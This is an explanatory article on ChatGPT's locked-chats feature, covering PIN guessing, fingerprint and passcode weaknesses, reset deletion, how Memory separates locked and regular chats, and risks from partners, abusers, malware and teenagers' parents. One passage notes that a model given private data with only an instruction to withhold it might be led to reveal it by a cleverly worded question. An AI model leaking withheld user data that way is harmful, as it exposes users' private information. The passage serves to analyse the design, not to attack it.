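OpenAI's launch announcement doesn't mention a limit on wrong PIN guesses, and neither do Tronco, McNeal, WinFuture or The News International. The four-digit PIN probably has one, because such limits are standard and easy to build. But without a published number, nobody outside the company can calculate a guesser's chance of getting in. A user could test this by entering a few wrong PINs on purpose, ideally before locking anything important, since the penalty for wrong guesses is also unknown.

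Other companies have decided that a PIN is too weak for some purposes. In August 2026 WhatsApp began replacing the six-digit PIN in its two-step verification with a password. WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is rolling out the account password feature* (2026) describes a password as far harder to guess if it mixes letters and numbers. But WhatsApp's PIN protected the whole account against strangers attacking from anywhere, while someone guessing a ChatGPT PIN must first get into the owner's account. OpenAI therefore has a better case for a short code, which people will also have to type much more often.

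### What the fingerprint check proves

When a user turns on device authentication, the ChatGPT app uses the phone's operating system to check their identity and doesn't send OpenAI their fingerprint or a picture of their face. On an iPhone, the sensor passes its reading to the Secure Enclave, a separate processor that compares it with the data stored when the owner set up Face ID or Touch ID. Android phones make the comparison in a similarly isolated part of the system. The app receives only the result of the check.

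These checks rarely let a stranger in. Apple's *Apple Platform Security* guide puts the chance that a random person could unlock someone else's phone at less than 1 in 1,000,000 for Face ID and 1 in 50,000 for Touch ID with one registered finger. With five registered fingers, the Touch ID figure rises to 1 in 10,000, the same as the chance of guessing a random four-digit PIN on the first try. But Apple warns that Face ID mistakes are more likely with twins, siblings who look alike, and children under 13, whose faces may not have developed enough distinct features. The Face ID figure can therefore understate the risk within a family.

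Google's *Android Compatibility Definition Document*, which sets requirements for phone makers, allows a fingerprint or face sensor to accept the wrong person at most once in 50,000 attempts. Google also grades sensors by how often they accept a fake, such as a photograph or a moulded fingerprint. Sensors in the strongest class may accept up to 7% of the fakes in a standard test, and those in the next class up to 20%. Developers can choose which classes their Android app allows, but the launch coverage doesn't include OpenAI's choice.

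All these figures describe how well a sensor recognizes the people registered on the phone. A match doesn't prove that the person owns the ChatGPT account. Many couples register both partners' fingerprints for convenience, and an iPhone can store a second face as an "alternate appearance". If the owner turns on device authentication for locked chats, a partner registered this way could presumably open them too.

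The phone's passcode is a bigger weakness. Fingerprint readers fail on wet hands, so phones normally let people enter a passcode instead. Apple and Google let app developers choose whether to accept it. OpenAI lists "your device unlock method" among the ways to open locked chats. On an Android phone, that can mean the PIN, pattern or password that unlocks the screen. Where ChatGPT accepts the phone's passcode, anyone who knows it may be able to open the chats without the account PIN.

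This would undo the protection in one of the most common situations. A parent might give a child the phone's passcode to play games, then lock a chat about a biopsy with a PIN the child doesn't know. If the parent has also turned on device unlock, the child might be able to open the chat with the passcode. The PIN would still protect the chat on the web and on the desktop, but not on that phone.

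Refusing the passcode wouldn't completely solve the problem, because someone who knows it can usually register their own face or fingerprint in the phone's settings. Apple and Google give developers ways to detect this, so an app can, for example, ask for its own PIN again after such a change. Banking apps often do this. The launch coverage also leaves out whether ChatGPT does.

If other people know a phone's passcode, its owner should therefore leave device authentication off for locked chats and use only the account PIN. The PIN should differ from the passcode, since otherwise those people could unlock the chats with it. Device authentication is probably the better choice on a phone whose passcode is secret, because it is quicker and an onlooker can't learn a fingerprint by watching.

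### Changing the PIN and resetting it

Changing a PIN in ChatGPT works very differently from resetting it, although both options are under Settings > Security and login > Account PIN.

The News International explains that users change the PIN by entering the current one and choosing another. A user who suspects that a colleague has seen the PIN can replace it in a few seconds without losing any chats.

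Resetting is for users who have forgotten the PIN. It permanently deletes every locked chat, anything ChatGPT remembered only within locked chats, and files and other content that only the old PIN protected. Files that were already in Space before the user attached them should remain, because the lock never hid them there.

Nobody can reverse the deletion, including OpenAI's support staff. Administrators of company or university workspaces can't help either, Tronco reports, because they can't reset a user's PIN or unlock the chats. This also protects employees, because an administrator can't use a reset to wipe their locked chats. But if an employee locks the only copy of some useful work and forgets the PIN, no one can recover it for them.

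People who use a fingerprint every day may be the most likely to forget the PIN, because they hardly ever type it. They might not notice until they try to open a locked chat on a computer, where only the PIN works. They can't change it from the phone, because that requires the current PIN.

A user who can still get into the area with a fingerprint may be able to rescue their conversations by unlocking each chat, which would return it to the regular history, before resetting the PIN. WinFuture describes a further confirmation when the user unlocks a chat, but doesn't specify whether this involves the PIN. If it does, the user could at least open the chats and copy the important parts. Anything that ChatGPT remembered only within locked chats would probably still be lost.

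### Why a forgotten PIN costs so much

Deleting the chats when the PIN is reset is harsh, but it protects them from someone holding the owner's unlocked phone. Many services let people who forget a password set a new one through an emailed link, which offers little protection in this case because the email app is probably open too. If a reset kept the chats, a snooping partner could request one, read the code in the owner's email, choose a new PIN and open everything. With deletion, the partner would find an empty folder.

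This protection also means that owners who forget their PIN can lose their locked chats. For someone who has locked a year of notes about an illness, losing them may be worse than having a relative read them. McNeal and Tronco warned readers about the deletion in their launch coverage, and Tronco's headline mentions it. The risk is easy to underestimate when setting the PIN because people rarely expect to forget four digits.

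An intruder with access to an open session who can't read the locked chats might still be able to delete them by resetting the PIN, out of spite or to get rid of evidence. The risk depends on what ChatGPT requires before a reset. WinFuture reports that the user must pass an identity check before choosing a new PIN, but doesn't describe the check.

A request for the account password would stop most people who borrow the phone, but not a spouse who knows the password or can open the phone's password manager. A code sent by email would stop far fewer, because someone holding the phone can often read the owner's email, which also makes an emailed reset unsafe. If WinFuture is right, an open session alone is not enough, but the danger remains for anyone whose phone also gives access to the password or email used for the check.

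OpenAI could have reduced both risks with a waiting period. It already uses one in Advanced Account Security, where a user who has lost access can enter a single-use recovery key and OpenAI unlocks the account 48 hours later. A similar delay before a PIN reset, with a warning to the owner's other devices, would give the owner time to cancel a malicious request. A recovery key for locked chats would also let forgetful users keep them, as long as they hadn't left the key in the same email account or on the same phone. But many people would lose the key too, and a snooper might find it. Deletion is simpler and doesn't require the user to store anything safely.

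### Why the PIN would make a poor encryption key

OpenAI appears to have chosen the rule that a forgotten PIN destroys the locked chats, rather than being forced into it by encryption. According to the company, locking a chat doesn't create end-to-end encryption "or a separate encrypted vault". Users might reasonably assume otherwise, because some encrypted services can't recover a user's data after a forgotten password, which is needed to decrypt it.

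A four-digit PIN would be far too short to serve as an encryption key on its own. If an app derived the key from the PIN alone by a fixed calculation, anyone who obtained a copy of the encrypted chats could try 0000, 0001 and so on until the text became readable. This is called offline guessing. A limit on wrong attempts makes a short PIN tolerable in ordinary use, but it wouldn't apply here because no server counts the guesses.

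Designers can slow offline guessing by making each guess require more computation, but this gives little protection when there are only 10,000 possible PINs. If each guess took a full second, one computer would try every PIN in under three hours, and a hundred computers would need less than two minutes. For the search to take one computer a year on average, each guess would have to take about an hour and three-quarters, and the owner would have to wait just as long to open the chats with the correct PIN.

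A random four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, which gives it about 13 bits of security (2 to the power of 13 is 8,192). Modern encryption keys usually have at least 128 bits, and each additional bit doubles the number of possible keys.

Phones can still protect encrypted data with a short passcode because they combine it with a second secret. Every iPhone has a unique key built into its processor that software can't read. The phone needs both the key and the passcode to decrypt the owner's data, so an attacker can't copy the data to a faster computer and guess the passcode there. According to Apple's guide, each attempt on the phone takes about 80 milliseconds. At that speed, trying every four-digit code would take only 13 minutes, so the phone also imposes increasingly long delays after wrong attempts. The owner can also set the phone to erase its data after ten wrong attempts.

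Since OpenAI describes no such vault, a person who borrows a phone has to guess the PIN through ChatGPT, where the company can limit the attempts. Offline guessing could still matter if criminals broke into OpenAI and stole its records of users' PINs. Companies normally scramble the passwords and PINs they store, but a thief could test all 10,000 possibilities against each record just as quickly, unless OpenAI mixed in a secret that it kept somewhere else. The stolen PINs would be most valuable to the thief if they also worked elsewhere, which is a good reason not to reuse a bank card's PIN.

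## What ChatGPT remembers from a locked chat

Even a PIN that nobody can guess protects only the transcript of a chat. Memory can still bring details from the chat into answers elsewhere in the account, where someone may see them without looking for secrets. *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, the OpenAI post that introduced Memory, gives the example of a kindergarten teacher who prefers 50-minute lessons with follow-up activities. ChatGPT remembers this when the teacher asks for help with lesson plans. If it had remembered a diet that the teacher's doctor had ordered, a colleague who borrowed the laptop and asked for dinner ideas could learn about the diet from the answer.

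### What the Memory controls do

ChatGPT's memory doesn't keep every detail of every conversation. OpenAI says ChatGPT looks for remembered information only when doing so is likely to improve an answer. ChatGPT may also use this information to word a web search, for example by adding the user's dietary preferences to a search for restaurants.

Memory comes in two versions, and some accounts can switch between them. The newer one continually updates a broad summary of what ChatGPT knows about the user, while the older one keeps a list of separate saved memories. The controls are under Settings > Personalization > Memory, and some have misleading names or side effects:

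- **Don't mention this again** makes ChatGPT less likely to refer to something, but doesn't delete the chat, file or email it came from.
- **Delete and turn off memory** erases what the summary shows but leaves the chats. If the user later turns Memory back on, ChatGPT may learn the same things again from chats still in the history.
- **Reference chat history**, when the user turns it off, schedules everything ChatGPT has gathered from past chats for deletion within 30 days. Saved memories stay.

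Users can't easily check whether ChatGPT has forgotten something, such as a diagnosis. The summary can omit details, and the list of sources under an answer may not show everything that shaped the answer.

### A model with two stores

The rules for locked chats are easier to follow if we imagine two stores of memories, R for regular and L for locked:

- A regular chat reads from R and writes to R.
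- A locked chat reads from both R and L, but new messages in it feed only L.

The two stores are a model of the behavior OpenAI describes. The company hasn't published how its servers separate memories, and the real system may contain nothing like two stores.

This is the rule that the August strings had described and OpenAI kept at launch. It applies only when Memory is on.

It makes sense for locked chats to use information from regular chats, but not the reverse. A locked chat about a treatment is more useful if ChatGPT already knows from regular chats that the user works nights and is allergic to penicillin, and anyone reading the answer has already got past the lock. If regular chats used information from locked ones, that information would appear in chats that have no lock.

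All locked chats share the same memory. A user might lock one chat about a biopsy and another about a possible divorce, then open the biopsy chat to show their spouse. If the spouse types a question there, ChatGPT could draw on what it remembers from the divorce chat.

### From Monday to Thursday

Suppose on Monday a user tells ChatGPT in a regular chat that a biopsy found lymphoma, and asks what the pathology report means. On Tuesday the user locks the chat. On Wednesday they open it without removing the lock, and add that chemotherapy starts in three weeks and that they haven't told their employer.

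On Thursday a colleague borrows the user's laptop and asks in a regular chat, "What do you know about me?" ChatGPT may mention the lymphoma, because it could have stored the diagnosis in R on Monday, and locking the chat on Tuesday didn't remove it. It shouldn't mention the chemotherapy or the employer, because Wednesday's messages could add only to L. If the user asks the same question in another locked chat, the answer may include all of these details.

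The plan also affects whether the diagnosis reaches the colleague. According to OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT*, regular chats on Enterprise and Edu plans can use ChatGPT's memory but can't refer to other chats, so the diagnosis could reach the colleague only if ChatGPT had saved it as a memory.

OpenAI doesn't say whether ChatGPT can form new memories from a chat's earlier messages after the user locks it. It says that regular Memory may use "the full conversation" after the user unlocks a chat, which suggests that it can't do so while the chat is locked. But the rule that keeps messages out of regular chats covers only those sent after locking.

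To remove Monday's diagnosis from R, the user has to delete it everywhere that ChatGPT could find it. OpenAI's instructions cover:

- the saved memory and any mention in the memory summary
- the chat in which the user first shared the information
- other regular or archived chats that mention it
- files in Library
- connected apps, such as a Gmail account containing an email from the hospital.

But the user first shared the diagnosis in the chat they locked because they wanted to keep it. OpenAI wrote these instructions for chats in general and doesn't say whether ChatGPT could restore a deleted memory to R from a locked chat.

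A cautious user can get around this by starting a new chat in the Locked chats area, pasting in the parts worth keeping, and deleting the original. WinFuture reports that users can start a chat there once they have locked at least one. The pasted text is a new message in a locked chat, so it should feed only L. The user still has to delete the diagnosis from the other places on the list, and the changes can take time to reach Memory.

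Starting in the locked area on Monday would have been easier, because the diagnosis would then never have entered R. Someone who has never locked a chat can make this possible by locking a trivial one first.

Khamis had proposed requiring a PIN for answers based on Memory. That check would have stopped the colleague on Thursday, no matter when the user had locked the chat, but owners would also have had to enter the PIN for many ordinary answers.

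### A similar rule from 1973

Military computers posed a similar problem when people with different security clearances shared one machine. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, described such a machine mathematically for MITRE, a US research organization. Their model has subjects, which are programs running on behalf of users, and objects, such as files. A subject S may have access to an object O only if both of these conditions hold:

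clearance(S) ≥ classification(O)

categories(S) ⊇ categories(O)

The subject's clearance must be at least as high as the object's classification. The subject must also have every "need-to-know" category attached to the object, such as a project. For reading, this rule is now called the simple security property, or "no read up".

This rule alone doesn't stop a program with a high clearance from reading a secret file and copying its contents into a file that anyone can open. Bell and LaPadula had warned that a program must not append information to a file with a lower classification than the information itself. Their later work addressed this with the \*-property (pronounced "star property"). Bell's *Secure Computer Systems* (1974), a later volume in the series, shows that this property implies "no write down", meaning that a program reading one object while writing to another must write to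 an object whose security level is at least as high as that of the object it reads.

If we treat R as the lower level and L as the higher one, OpenAI's rule looks much the same. A regular chat can't read up into L, and a locked chat can read down into R but can't write down into R.

The analogy no longer holds when a user locks an existing chat, because this raises the chat's classification after ChatGPT may already have used its contents at the lower level. Bell and LaPadula first proved their system secure assuming that clearances and classifications never change, then extended the proof to systems that can raise a subject's clearance or lower an object's classification. They had no documented results for raising an object's classification, and suspected that it would cast serious doubt on whether the system was workable.

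Unlocking a chat corresponds to lowering its classification, which the extended proof allows. But the proof is too permissive, because a system could lower every file to the lowest level, remove all the need-to-know categories, let everyone read everything and still count as secure. McLean (1987) objected more generally that the model's central theorem holds even for systems that contradict the idea of security behind it. A ChatGPT user who unlocks a chat may likewise expose all of it to regular Memory without breaking any rule.

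The two systems also offer different kinds of assurance. Bell and LaPadula wanted absolute rather than probable guarantees, and stressed that their proof was worthless if a program could get around the rules. OpenAI has only described how locked chats are supposed to behave, and its description fits two designs. The software could withhold everything in L from the language model during a regular chat, so that the model couldn't reveal it. Or it could give the model everything with an instruction to keep some of it private, in which case a cleverly worded question might get it out. The first design is the obvious choice, but OpenAI's description doesn't rule out the second.

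### Project-only memory

Users can also separate memories by choosing project-only memory for a project. Chats in that project can refer to each other but not to saved memories or chats outside the project, and chats outside can't refer to them.

This resembles Bell and LaPadula's need-to-know categories. If the project has one category and everything else has another, neither side can read the other because each lacks the other's category.

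OpenAI introduced the setting in August 2025. Willison, who had asked for memory within projects that May, called it the feature they had most wanted from ChatGPT's memory. Users can now change the setting for an existing project, but the change may take a few hours.

When a user switches an existing project to project-only memory, OpenAI removes the project's information from memory used elsewhere. Locking a chat doesn't do this. If Monday's conversation about lymphoma had taken place in a project, switching the project to project-only memory on Tuesday should have stopped ChatGPT from using the diagnosis in regular chats.

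However, project-only memory doesn't hide anything from someone using an open account. They can open the project without a PIN, and search still finds its chats.

| | Locked chat | Chat with project-only memory |
|---|---|---|
| Needs a PIN or device authentication | Yes | No |
| Hidden from regular search | Yes | No |
| Can use regular memories | Yes | No |
| New messages can reach regular memories | No | No |
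| Removes what regular Memory already held | No | Yes, after switching an existing project |
| Keeps private subjects apart | No, locked chats share memories | Yes, in separate projects |

A user who wants both kinds of protection could try switching a project to project-only memory before locking one of its chats. But locking moves the chat to the Locked chats area, and OpenAI doesn't explain which memory rules then apply to the chat's older messages. It also doesn't say whether switching the project removes memories that ChatGPT formed before the user moved the chat into the project.

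### Where information can still cross

The table shows the main ways in which information from a locked chat could reach a regular one, and how far OpenAI documents them.

| Situation | What a regular chat may use | OpenAI's documentation |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT remembered something before the user locked the chat | What it remembered | Explicit |
| The user sends new messages in the locked chat | Nothing from those messages | Explicit |
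| The user returns the chat to regular status | The full conversation | Explicit |
| The user copies text into a regular chat | The copied text | Follows from the rules for regular chats |
| A file or connected app contains the same information | The relevant content | Covered only by the general rules for Memory |

If a user unlocks a chat, ChatGPT may retain details from it even after the user locks it again. Suppose the user unlocks the lymphoma chat on Friday and locks it again on Saturday. In between, ChatGPT may add Wednesday's details about the chemotherapy and the employer to R. Locking the chat again won't remove them, because locking never removes what ChatGPT already remembers. OpenAI documents both rules but doesn't state this consequence or say how soon Memory starts using an unlocked chat.

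This also affects users who unlock their chats to save them before resetting a forgotten PIN. They could turn Memory off first and lock the chats again before turning it back on. But on accounts with a separate chat history setting, turning that setting off also schedules for deletion everything ChatGPT has learned from other chats.

No memory rule can stop users from copying text themselves. Someone who pastes Wednesday's treatment plan into a regular chat to have it translated has put it in R. Bell and LaPadula's model had the same limitation, since it covered only what happened inside the computer. Bell later exempted some programs from the \*-property, but only if someone had shown that they wouldn't leak information, whereas ChatGPT users can move any text they like.

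A pathology report that was in Space before the user attached it to the chat stays available there. OpenAI lists files in Library among the sources for Memory but doesn't say whether Memory also uses files in Space. If it does, ChatGPT could get the diagnosis from the report even after the user has deleted both the saved memory and the original chat.

If ChatGPT mentions the lymphoma in a regular chat, it may list the conversation from Monday as a source under its answer. The lock should prevent the colleague from opening that conversation, but OpenAI doesn't say whether the list would still show the chat's title.

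OpenAI doesn't explain where users can review memories from locked chats. If these appear in the ordinary memory summary, anyone using the open account can read them without the PIN, but if they don't appear anywhere, the owner can't easily check or correct them. Project-only memory is similarly hard to check or correct, since OpenAI confirms that users can't see a list of what ChatGPT remembers within a project. Users may also be unable to tell whether deleting a locked chat removes what ChatGPT learned from it, although resetting the PIN does remove memories stored only in locked chats.

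Users can test whether memories from locked chats stay out of regular ones by using a made-up fact. For example, they could say in a locked chat that they have an iguana, then ask about their pets in another locked chat and in a regular one. If ChatGPT mentions the iguana only in the locked chat, the separation worked in that case. If it mentions the iguana in neither, it may not have remembered it at all, so the test is inconclusive.

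## Whom the lock keeps out at the device

A lock against people nearby matters most to users who tell ChatGPT things they hide from those people. Many users seem to do this. DuckDuckGo's *The AI Privacy Problem* (2026) reports a survey of nearly 2,000 US adults in which 32% of AI users had told a chatbot something they kept from a close friend, parent, colleague, doctor or therapist. The figure was 43% among parents who use AI and 25% among users with no children at home.

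The question is broad enough that someone who told ChatGPT and a spouse about a rash, but not a colleague, might count. The published results also don't separate health from money or relationships, and DuckDuckGo has an interest in the answer because it promotes its own AI chat service as private. But ChatGPT alone has 1.2 billion weekly users, a figure Tronco takes from an OpenAI event in September 2026, so even a much smaller share than 32% would be a very large number of people.

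### How often people snoop

Asking people whether they have gone through someone else's phone doesn't work well. "Most people would not honestly answer this question," even in an anonymous survey, Konstantin Beznosov, a computer security researcher, told Motherboard. He helped produce the best-known estimate, in *Snooping on Mobile Phones* (Marques, Muslukhov and colleagues, 2016), which used an indirect method called a list experiment.

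In a standard list experiment, the researchers show one group several harmless statements and ask only how many are true of them. A second group gets the same list plus the sensitive statement, here about looking through someone's phone without permission. Nobody reveals which statements apply to them, but the researchers can compare the averages:

share who snooped ≈ average count with the sensitive statement − average count without it

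If the averages were 2.11 and 1.80, for example, the estimate would be 31%.

That is the share Marques and colleagues estimated had snooped within the previous year. They recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. There were 1,381 of them, according to Help Net Security's *Your nearest and dearest are snooping on your phone* (2016). People who take surveys there aren't typical of the country, so the researchers weighted the results to match the US population, which brought the estimate down to one adult in five.

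The method's anonymity makes its estimates less precise. If the two groups were equal in size and people's counts typically varied by about one statement, the margin of error on the 31% would be roughly plus or minus ten percentage points. The study also measured how many people snooped, not how many had their phones searched, so it doesn't show that one phone owner in five was a victim.

Marques and colleagues expected snooping to grow as more people adopted smartphones. Their ten-year-old estimate predates ChatGPT, so it can't show how many people read each other's chats. A week after OpenAI began releasing the lock, Haupt (2026), in *The New Relationship Minefield*, described people finding painful secrets in their partners' AI conversations and asked therapists how to handle the discovery. The article is evidence that this happens, but it doesn't measure how often.

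### A shared screen and a borrowed phone

OpenAI says the lock can help in two situations, when sharing a screen and when using a shared device. How it would hold up against a thief, someone threatening the user, or malware has to be inferred from OpenAI's published rules.

A colleague watching a shared screen sees whatever the owner displays but can't click on anything. The lock keeps a locked chat's title, such as "Biopsy results," out of the sidebar and any search the owner runs during the meeting. The colleague can still read the titles of regular chats, and if the owner asks ChatGPT a question, ChatGPT may include something it remembered from the locked chat before the owner locked it.

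Komando (2026), in *How to lock a ChatGPT chat so nobody sees it*, suggests asking ChatGPT before the meeting what it remembers that the user wouldn't want a client to see. This is sensible, but the answer would list what the user wants hidden, and a regular chat would save that list in the history. A temporary chat with personalization switched on avoids that. A locked chat is the wrong place for the check, because the answer there may also draw on other locked chats.

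The lock works well when a child borrows an unlocked phone for a few minutes, because the child usually has no interest in guessing a PIN. The exception is when the child knows the phone's passcode and the parent has turned on device authentication. A parent who has just been reading a locked chat should also select "Lock now" before handing over the phone.

A borrower might even be able to lock owners out of their own chats if they have never used the lock. TechRadar describes choosing a PIN as part of locking the first chat and mentions no other check. If there isn't one, a brother using his sister's open account could lock her chats with his own PIN. She might then have to reset the PIN to remove it, which would delete the chats. The launch coverage reports no case of this, but users can guard against it by setting a PIN before they lend out the phone, even if they don't plan to lock anything.

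### Partners, thieves and old logins

A partner who knows the phone's passcode has many chances to look and knows what to look for. If device authentication is on, that passcode may be enough to open the locked chats.

Even if nobody gets past the PIN, it protects only the locked chat. The same phone may also contain an email from the hospital, a calendar entry for the scan and messages to a friend about the result. A partner who wants to know about the biopsy can read those, or try asking ChatGPT in a regular chat. The lock is more useful when the owner has discussed something only with ChatGPT, which DuckDuckGo's survey suggests is fairly common.

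A thief who snatches an unlocked phone has the same open apps but is probably more interested in the owner's bank account than in the biopsy. The lock should keep the thief out of the hidden chats unless the thief also watched the owner type the passcode. Regular chats remain readable, but the owner can protect all the chats by logging out of ChatGPT everywhere from another device, so the separate lock is most useful before the owner notices the theft. If the app stores copies of locked chats on the phone, someone with specialist tools might still recover them after the logout.

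The person reading the chats may also be somewhere else, such as a former partner whose laptop is still signed in to the account after a separation. Locked chats should be hidden there too, since the PIN belongs to the account, and the former partner can't use the owner's fingerprint or phone passcode. But they can still read new regular chats, ask ChatGPT what it remembers, and guess PINs at leisure, subject to any limit OpenAI sets.

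If the former partner is signed in to the account on their own phone, that phone recognizes them and not the account's owner. ChatGPT therefore needs to ask for the account PIN before anyone turns on device authentication on a new phone. Otherwise, the former partner could open the owner's locked chats with their own face.

Logging out everywhere and changing the password would end this access. The shorter sessions in Advanced Account Security also help with forgotten logins, but OpenAI doesn't offer that setting for enterprise-managed accounts.

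### When someone demands the PIN

The lock stops someone who demands the PIN in person only as long as the owner refuses to give it. The same PIN opens the whole locked area, so the owner can't show one harmless conversation and keep the others closed. Device authentication offers even less protection, because an attacker can hold the phone up to the owner's face or force the owner's finger onto the sensor.

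Some security tools have a duress code, a second code that opens a harmless decoy or erases the hidden material. OpenAI describes nothing like this for locked chats. Resetting the PIN would destroy the conversations, but the owner would have to do it before being confronted, and an empty folder might further anger the person confronting them.

The other person is more likely to demand access if the "Locked chats" entry in the sidebar shows them that there are chats to ask for. The entry hides the chats' titles, so a suspicious partner can't tell from it what they are about. WinFuture's description of the area suggests that the entry appears only after someone has locked a chat. If so, it reveals that the owner has used the lock. It would reveal nothing about the owner if it appeared in every account.

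### Malware that records the screen

Malware that records the screen captures any locked chat the owner opens while the phone or computer is infected. The lock still protects the chats the owner leaves closed, but the recording may also include the PIN, and an attacker who can control the device remotely could then use it to open them.

Unlocking with a fingerprint keeps the PIN out of a screen recording, but the recording still captures the conversation. Android lets developers mark a screen as secure, which blocks screenshots and ordinary recordings. This would also hide the chat if the owner shared the phone's screen in a meeting. OpenAI didn't mention such a block in its launch announcement. Even with one, some Android malware could still take the text directly by misusing the functions that read the screen aloud for blind users.

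This threat can also come from a partner, who can install commercial spyware in a few minutes if they know the passcode. A user who suspects this should assume that the partner can see anything opened on that phone, including locked chats.

### How other locks compare

Other companies made different choices about the code and the visible entrance for their own locks. The table compares their designs at launch.

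| Lock | What it hides | What opens it | Can the user hide the entrance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT locked chats | Selected chats | Account PIN, or device authentication on phones | OpenAI describes no way to do so |
| WhatsApp Chat Lock | Selected chats | The phone's own authentication, or a separate secret code | Yes, with a secret code |
| Google Photos Locked Folder | Selected photos and videos | The phone's screen lock | No |
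| Hidden apps on iPhones, from iOS 18 | Whole apps | Face ID, Touch ID or the phone's passcode | No, a "Hidden" folder stays in the App Library |
| Private space on Android, from Android 15 | Whole apps | The phone's screen lock or a separate one | Yes |

WhatsApp offers the best protection against a suspicious partner. It introduced Chat Lock in May 2023 and added a secret code that November. A user who sets a code can hide the locked folder from the chat list, so that it appears only when someone types the code into the search bar. Anyone who doesn't know the code sees an ordinary list of chats. OpenAI could copy this fairly easily, since ChatGPT already has a search box.

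Anyone who knows the phone's passcode can open the Locked Folder in Google Photos, which McNeal named as the closest comparison, because the folder has no code of its own. ChatGPT's locked chats are better protected against such a person if the user leaves device authentication off. The two phone systems hide whole apps, so hiding ChatGPT also hides its regular chats and stops a borrower from asking ChatGPT what it has saved in Memory. But the borrower then can't use ChatGPT at all, and the account stays open in any browser where the owner is signed in.

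Hiding the whole app also works for Gemini, Claude, Meta AI and Grok, whether or not those services can lock single conversations. McNeal mentions no other chatbot with a lock like ChatGPT's, but the article is a short news item about OpenAI, so this is weak evidence that none exists.

### Teenagers and their parents

The lock keeps out parents as well as siblings. If a teenager locks a chat about suicide or starving themselves, a parent who might once have noticed it on the family tablet no longer can. This could affect many families. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* cites a 2026 survey in which 40% of 9- to 17-year-olds mentioned ChatGPT when asked about the chatbots they had used.

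Since 18 August 2026, OpenAI has automatically given users a version of ChatGPT with extra protections if they say they are 13 to 17 or its software estimates that they are under 18, according to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*. Parents can also link their account to their teenager's. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* lists the settings they can then change, including voice, image generation, the use of saved memories, and quiet hours when the teenager can't use ChatGPT. A version of that page from late October, after the lock's release, lists no switch for locked chats.

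Linking accounts never lets parents read their teenager's conversations. A parent who wants to read a chat has to use the teenager's device or login, and the lock blocks that access.

OpenAI may send a linked parent a safety alert if trained reviewers identify a serious risk of self-harm or signs of disordered eating, or if it deactivates the teenager's account over conversations about violence. The alert describes the type of concern but doesn't include the conversation. OpenAI says that locking a chat doesn't override "safety requirements", so these alerts presumably work for locked chats too, although OpenAI doesn't specifically mention them there.

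The alerts may not be reliable enough to replace a parent's own checks. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the US children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts before and after the teen version launched. Its testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts and received no alerts. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics, so the institute suspected that they depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is.

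OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). A failure rate can't be calculated from that headline, which doesn't show how many of the 450 prompts should have triggered an alert. OpenAI also warns that alerts may not start until a few hours after a parent and teenager link their accounts, which could explain missing alerts on an account only hours old. But a parent would expect an explicit statement about suicide to trigger an alert even on a new account. The institute, which gets some of its funding from AI companies, published its results two weeks before OpenAI released locked chats, so they don't show whether locking a chat makes any difference.

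Some teenagers have no alerts. Either the parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, although the parent gets a notification if the teenager does. The institute's test accounts registered as adults never switched to the teen version, even after the testers told ChatGPT they were 13.

The case for letting teenagers lock chats is that some need to ask about subjects such as their sexuality, their religion or violence at home, and their parents would punish them for asking. OpenAI took a similar view of alerts in *Introducing parental controls*, where it promised to share only the information that parents or emergency responders need to protect a teenager, which is much less than a parent learns by reading the whole chat.

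The lock also adds less secrecy than it seems to, because teenagers could already delete a conversation or use a temporary chat, and both leave a parent less to find than a locked chat does. The new risk is that a teenager can continue a hidden conversation for months, with the earlier parts still available to ChatGPT. A switch for locked chats in the parental controls would therefore be reasonable for younger teenagers, but it would also give controlling parents another way to watch their children. Parents who find a "Locked chats" entry would probably learn more by asking about it than by demanding the PIN.

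### Wrongdoing and abuse

Adults can use the lock to hide an affair, a gambling debt or a crime. But someone hiding evidence has good reason to delete the chat rather than lock it with a four-digit code. The lock is more attractive to people who want to read the conversation again. It also doesn't prevent OpenAI or the courts from accessing the chat.

An adult who worries about what they might hide in a crisis can choose to name a trusted contact, whom OpenAI may notify if it has a serious concern about suicide. Unlike a parent using the parental controls, the contact gets no control over the account's settings.

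Someone living with an abuser may need to hide a conversation to stay safe. They may want to ask ChatGPT how to get a protection order, where to find a shelter or how to open a bank account in their own name. If the abuser only glances at the phone occasionally, a locked chat may be enough to hide the conversation without deleting the answers.

Many abusers do far more than glance, though, and could get past the lock by using the passcode, installing spyware or demanding the PIN. The "Locked chats" entry itself could provoke them to violence. A temporary chat is less likely to do so because it leaves nothing in the sidebar, but it doesn't help against spyware. Advocates for abuse victims commonly recommend using a device that the abuser has never had access to, such as a friend's phone or a library computer, and logging out afterwards.

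Some victims also keep a diary of incidents for the police or a family court. A locked chat is a poor place for the only copy, because an abuser who reset the PIN would erase it. A copy with a trusted friend or a lawyer would survive the reset.

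## What OpenAI, employers and courts can still read

The lock controls access only within ChatGPT. The conversation stays on OpenAI's servers, and OpenAI says locking a chat doesn't change how long it keeps the chat or whether it may train on it. Locking also doesn't override workspace policies, safety requirements or legal obligations. The user with lymphoma can hide the chemotherapy plan from a colleague who borrows the laptop, but in some workspaces the employer can still get the text.

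### How long OpenAI keeps a locked chat

OpenAI keeps a locked chat as long as any other saved chat. If someone on a personal plan locks a conversation and forgets about it for three years, OpenAI stores it for three years. OpenAI normally keeps its copy of a temporary chat for at most 30 days.

When a user deletes a saved chat, OpenAI schedules it for erasure within 30 days, with two exceptions. OpenAI may keep the chat longer to meet security or legal obligations, and it doesn't promise to erase a chat that it has already de-identified and separated from the account. ConductAtlas, a site that monitors companies' terms, quotes a passage in OpenAI's privacy policy that applies the second exception to data from users who let OpenAI use their content to improve its models. Those users may delete a chat too late to remove the de-identified copy. Removing a name doesn't always make a conversation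 anonymous, because a rare illness, a small town and a job title can together identify one person.

OpenAI doesn't give a separate erasure schedule for chats that a PIN reset deletes. If the usual schedule applies, the company could hold the data for up to 30 days after the owner permanently loses access to it, so resetting the PIN may not erase a conversation quickly.

Closing the account has much the same effect. According to OpenAI's *How to delete your account*, the company deletes the data within 30 days but may keep a limited set of it longer where the law requires or permits it.

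### Training and human readers

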